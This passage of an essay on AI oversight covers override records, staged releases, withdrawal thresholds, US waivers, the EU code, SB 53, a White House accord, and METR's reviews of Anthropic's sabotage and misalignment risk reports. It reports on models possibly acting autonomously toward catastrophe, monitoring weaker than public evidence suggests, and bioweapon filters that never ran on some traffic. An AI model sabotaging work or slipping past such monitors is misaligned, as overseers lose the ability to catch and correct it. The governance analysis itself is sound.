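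Employees also need a way to report an override that the company has left out of its records. Reports should go to someone who runs neither the product nor the safety teams, such as a director or an outside law firm. Anonymity won't protect someone who is the only expert on an issue, so the company could also require a director to approve the dismissal of anyone who reported a safety concern in the past year. An employee might report a concern just to gain that protection, but the director would only have to check the reason for the dismissal and could still approve it.

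Verifiers also need written rules about what they may tell outside evaluators. OpenAI and the safety researchers it dismissed in October disagree about whether Tomek Korbak's communication with METR was part of the reason for the dismissals. Clear, dated rules would make such a dispute easier to settle.

### Releasing in stages and withdrawing a system

In a staged release, like the narrow first release that McGregor and Hostetler recommend, a company starts with few users and lets the verifiers decide when to add more, which limits the harm from faults that testing missed. Suppose the cancer model marks the wrong lung in 1 of every 500 scans, and a hospital network runs 200,000 scans a year. If the company launches across the network and takes a month to notice, about 33 patients will get a wrong result. If it stops after the first 1,500 scans and checks them all, it can expect about three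 wrong results and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Doctors will quickly notice a mark on the wrong lung, but a missed tumor may stay hidden for a year, so the first hospitals also need a radiologist to read every scan.

The verifiers then have to keep testing. McGregor and Hostetler call this "continuous assurance" and model it on ordinary software engineering, where automated tests run after every change. For the cancer model, the verifiers would rerun the formal tests on each new version and compare its results in hospitals with what they had predicted from the tests. They need enough computing time and a product that accepts test data from any source.

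Some failures appear only after release because the safeguards don't cover all the traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

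Testing the filters would not have revealed that some traffic never reached them. Verifiers can find such gaps by writing a harmless message that the filter should block and sending it through every route each day. If the filter normally blocks 95% of these messages, the probability that it misses a given three in a row by chance is 1 in 8,000.

When the verifiers find a serious fault, they should be able to withdraw the system without permission from the people who launched it. The company therefore has to keep the previous version ready to run. OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o to return to, and restoring it still took about a day.

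The company should also decide in advance how many failures will trigger a withdrawal. Suppose the cancer model's pass mark allows about five confirmed misses a month, and misses occur independently. If ten misses in a month trigger an investigation, the verifiers will investigate needlessly in about 3% of months. If the miss rate doubles, they will catch it within one month about 54% of the time and within two months about 79%. Automatic withdrawal could wait for 15 misses in a month, which chance alone would produce about once in 4,000 months.

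Withdrawing a model also does harm if a hospital has come to depend on it, so the hospital needs a fallback plan before it starts using the model. A company cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so the first release of such a model is also the last stage and should meet the standard for wide use.

### Waivers in US federal agencies

US federal agencies already have to keep something close to an override record. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. If a system doesn't comply, they have to take it out of use safely.

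The assessment includes comments from a reviewer in the same agency who did not help develop the system. The official who accepts the risk receives these comments and signs.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system. The officer must first conclude in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency reports the waiver's scope, the reasons and the evidence to the budget office within 30 days of granting or revoking it.

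The agency also publishes a summary of each waiver, as far as the law allows, or a statement that it has none. That statement lets outsiders distinguish an agency with no waivers from one that hasn't reported. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this memorandum's 2024 predecessor, M-24-10, already included a clear process for waivers.

The chief AI officer also has the job of promoting AI in the agency, which weakens the arrangement. This is a small-scale version of the merger between product and verification teams that McGregor and Hostetler warn about. The second ground for a waiver can also be interpreted broadly, since many managers would describe their own operations as critical.

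Agencies can also avoid the waiver process. The officer can certify a pilot of limited size and duration, which exempts it from the minimum practices. Another official can decide that a system on the list of presumed high-impact uses isn't high-impact, although the agency has to publish a summary of that decision too. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

An AI company could copy most of this, but waivers should be granted by someone who isn't responsible for promoting the product. If the model changes every few weeks, reviews should also happen more than once a year.

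### The EU code and California's SB 53

The memorandum covers agencies that use AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models.

The EU code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies that sign it make particular people or bodies responsible for overseeing, managing and checking severe risks. They also have to let qualified outside evaluators test a model, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they looked for evaluators early and found nobody suitable.

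California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a frontier model, they must disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger and requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns responsibility to two OpenAI companies, one for California and an Irish one for the EU. The Irish company's directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes. Under the framework, OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, including independent evaluators. This leaves the choice to OpenAI, whereas the EU code makes outside evaluation the default. OpenAI might still use evaluators every time the code calls for them.

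OpenAI also records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Any company could add such conditions to its override records. An override for the cancer model could then end as soon as a hospital bought a new type of scanner, even months before the override was due to expire.

OpenAI checks at least every six months whether its report on its most capable models covered by the EU Act needs an update. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. But plans can change, as when OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that uses this exception should update the old report if it doesn't release the new model.

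When OpenAI makes a material change to the framework, it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders can check the published changes for weakened requirements, but they may see a change only after OpenAI has used it to approve a release.

Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU Act, SB 53 and earlier voluntary commitments from a summit in Seoul leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined. The EU code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts don't agree on what they are. Two developers could both comply while one tests far more thoroughly than the other, so an inspector still has to look at the tests.

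### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to prescribing separate teams. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on September 29, 2026. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

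*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. First, a company sets up controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

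The last layer could let verifiers reach the board without going through the executives who want to launch. But Mascellino doesn't say that the internal team, the auditor or the committee can stop a release.

The companies agreed on dates in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
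| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no audit a year later. The promise about the board is also weaker than the others. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet.

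Another problem is that each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards for the auditor to apply. An auditor who helps write the standards can make them stricter, but then has a stake in showing that they work. It would be safer for the auditor to comment on a draft and leave the final wording to the company and its board.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly. The signatories accepted, however, that laws might eventually follow. In October, the government's AI task force also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

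The companies will hire their own auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat once did, which creates a conflict of interest. The companies could reduce it without waiting for a law, for example by letting the task force assign auditors from an approved list and paying the auditors from a common fund.

### Evaluation authorities

The evaluation authorities that McGregor and Hostetler proposed would instead run the same test on every company's product in a category. They are modeled on Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical equipment since 1894 and whose "UL Listed" mark appears on most power adapters. With that mark, buyers don't have to understand the wiring or trust the manufacturer's own measurements.

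They illustrate the commercial appeal with their two invented companies. Both have built apps that screen résumés more fairly than any person, but nobody buys them because nobody trusts the companies' figures. Each hires an auditor. G-Corp pays its auditor a little extra to become the authority for the whole market, and other companies adopt the same test. N-Corp's app is just as good, but G-Corp wins the market because N-Corp's results come from a different audit and buyers can't compare them with anyone else's.

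This gives a company a selfish reason to support independent testing. But it also means that the authority gets its initial funding from one of the companies it will judge, as FrontierMath did, and that company gets a head start on the test. An industry could avoid this if all the sellers, or the hospitals and employers that buy the products, shared the cost.

The comparison with electrical equipment also has limits. A power adapter stays as the factory made it, but a developer can change an AI model overnight, so a mark of approval would have to name the model's version and lapse when the developer changed the model. An authority could probably write a good test for résumé screening or tumor detection, but a test for a general-purpose model would be much harder to write.

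For the most advanced models, Jackson and colleagues call for independent evaluation, institutions that keep estimates of risk up to date, and "tiered disclosure", in which different readers see different amounts of detail. For example, the public might learn whether a model passed and how sure the evaluators were, a regulator might get the full results, and only the evaluators would see the test questions. Tiering protects the test and the company's secrets, but the public has to trust the people who see more.

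### What METR could and could not see at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much that trust depends on the terms of access. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR. Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6.

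The review that METR published on October 20, 2026 had a narrower basis. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments and didn't change any conclusions.

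Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the report's public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

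That last finding is a good argument for letting reviewers see the private version, because they could tell readers that the hidden evidence was unfavorable without revealing it. But they had only the report, so they couldn't check it against Anthropic's own records. Reviewers in that position can find a weak argument or an admitted fault, but will probably miss an incident that the company left out.

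Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. Under Tam's proposed ranking of auditors, a company's own model is a weak check on the company's case for that model, so METR's review added more than another review like Claude's would have.

Anthropic then gave METR much more access. According to the Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) by Akinai Kanehiro (春夏冬かねひろ), Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

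The first results of closer access appeared on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether the findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

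Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would interest its rivals. But a company could give the same reason for withholding evidence that was merely embarrassing, and a reader couldn't tell which kind had been withheld. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

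Anthropic made no redactions in October and some in November, but METR saw far more in November, and there was more to redact. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness. It is more useful to know what the reviewers saw, whether they were free to describe what the company removed, and whether the removed material would have changed the conclusion. For an earlier pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addresses the last point, stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

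Even with full access, METR can't block a release, and its reviews can arrive late. Its review of the risks from models that Anthropic had in July was published on November 5, almost four months later. Findings that late can improve a company's next decision, but the previous one has already affected people.

### Which records to ask for

An inspector can be a director, a regulator, an outside auditor or a large customer. Many useful records contain only dates and counts, which a company can share without revealing anything about its models.

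| Record | How to read it | What should prompt questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-mark changes | Compare the date of each change with the date of the first results | Most changes come after the results and lower the mark |
| Test-access logs | Compare the verifiers' log with the records of the computers that ran the tests | More runs than the log shows, or runs by engineers |
| Days allowed for testing | Count from the delivery of the final version to the launch | The biggest launches get the fewest days |
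| Blocks | Look at which products the verifiers blocked | No block has ever affected an important product |
| Overrides | Check the signatory, the expiry date and what happened after release | Expired overrides still in force, or repeated renewals with the same reasons |
| Withdrawals | Measure the time from the first report of a fault to the withdrawal | Users stop the company sooner than its verifiers do |

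A single odd entry proves little, but a pattern can be hard to dismiss. Suppose a company changed ten pass marks after seeing results, and nine of the changes lowered the mark. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the mark, at least nine of the ten would lower it only about 1% of the time.

An average testing time can look adequate even when the most important launches get little testing. A company might have a median of 15 days because it spends three weeks on each minor update, while it tests its flagship model for three days. The inspector should therefore ask for the dates of the five largest launches separately.

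A release that bypassed the verifiers won't be on the company's list of sign-offs. The inspector should therefore choose 30 products at random from those in use, including internal tools and small trials, and ask for the sign-off for each. If a tenth of the products in use have no sign-off, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such product.

### Two companies with no overrides

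Suppose two companies each report that they had no overrides last year. An inspector gets these figures:

| Record for the year | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Systems submitted for a verdict | 40 | 40 |
| Systems blocked | 6 | 0 |
| Overrides recorded | 0 | 0 |
| Pass marks lowered after results | 0 | 4 |
| Runs on the evaluation data | 52 | 190 |
| Median working days for testing | 15 | 4 |
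| Serious faults found when outsiders retested 20 released systems | 1 system | 6 systems |

At Company A, the verifiers blocked six systems and nobody overruled them, which suggests that the company respects their verdicts. The inspector should still check which systems they blocked. If all six were minor, the company has yet to show that it would accept a block on a product it cares about.

At Company B, nobody overruled the verifiers because they never objected. That could be good news, because if the verifiers worked with the engineers from the beginning, most faults may have been gone before the formal test. Suppose only 1% of the systems were still unsafe by then, and the verifiers would flag 90% of the unsafe systems and 1% of the safe ones. They would have a 47% chance of flagging none of the 40 systems. If 10% of the systems were unsafe, and the verifiers would still flag 90% of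 those but also 10% of the safe ones, that chance would be about 1 in 2,800.

Company B's other records make a favorable explanation for its zero overrides less likely. The company ran nearly five formal tests per system, and in the earlier example of lucky passes, five attempts more than doubled the chance that a model would pass when it should fail. It also lowered four pass marks after seeing the results. If it did so to let systems through, its true count of overrides is at least four.

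The outside tests support the same conclusion but don't prove it. If systems from both companies were equally likely to have a serious fault, a split at least as uneven as one against six would still occur about 9% of the time. Company B's products might also be harder to build. The inspector could ask the outside testers to retest the other 20 systems, and could also ask whether the verifiers raised problems during development that the engineers then fixed.

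If the records are still ambiguous, the inspector can test the verifiers directly. With the board's permission, someone plants a serious fault in each of five systems that the company won't release, and submits the systems for a verdict in the usual way. Verifiers who would normally block 80% of such systems have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of blocking none. If they block none, the inspector can use their test logs to help explain why. If no test exposed the faults, the verifiers need better tests or more time. If the tests exposed the faults and the verifiers approved the systems anyway, the inspector should ask them, without their managers in the room, what they expected to happen if they objected.
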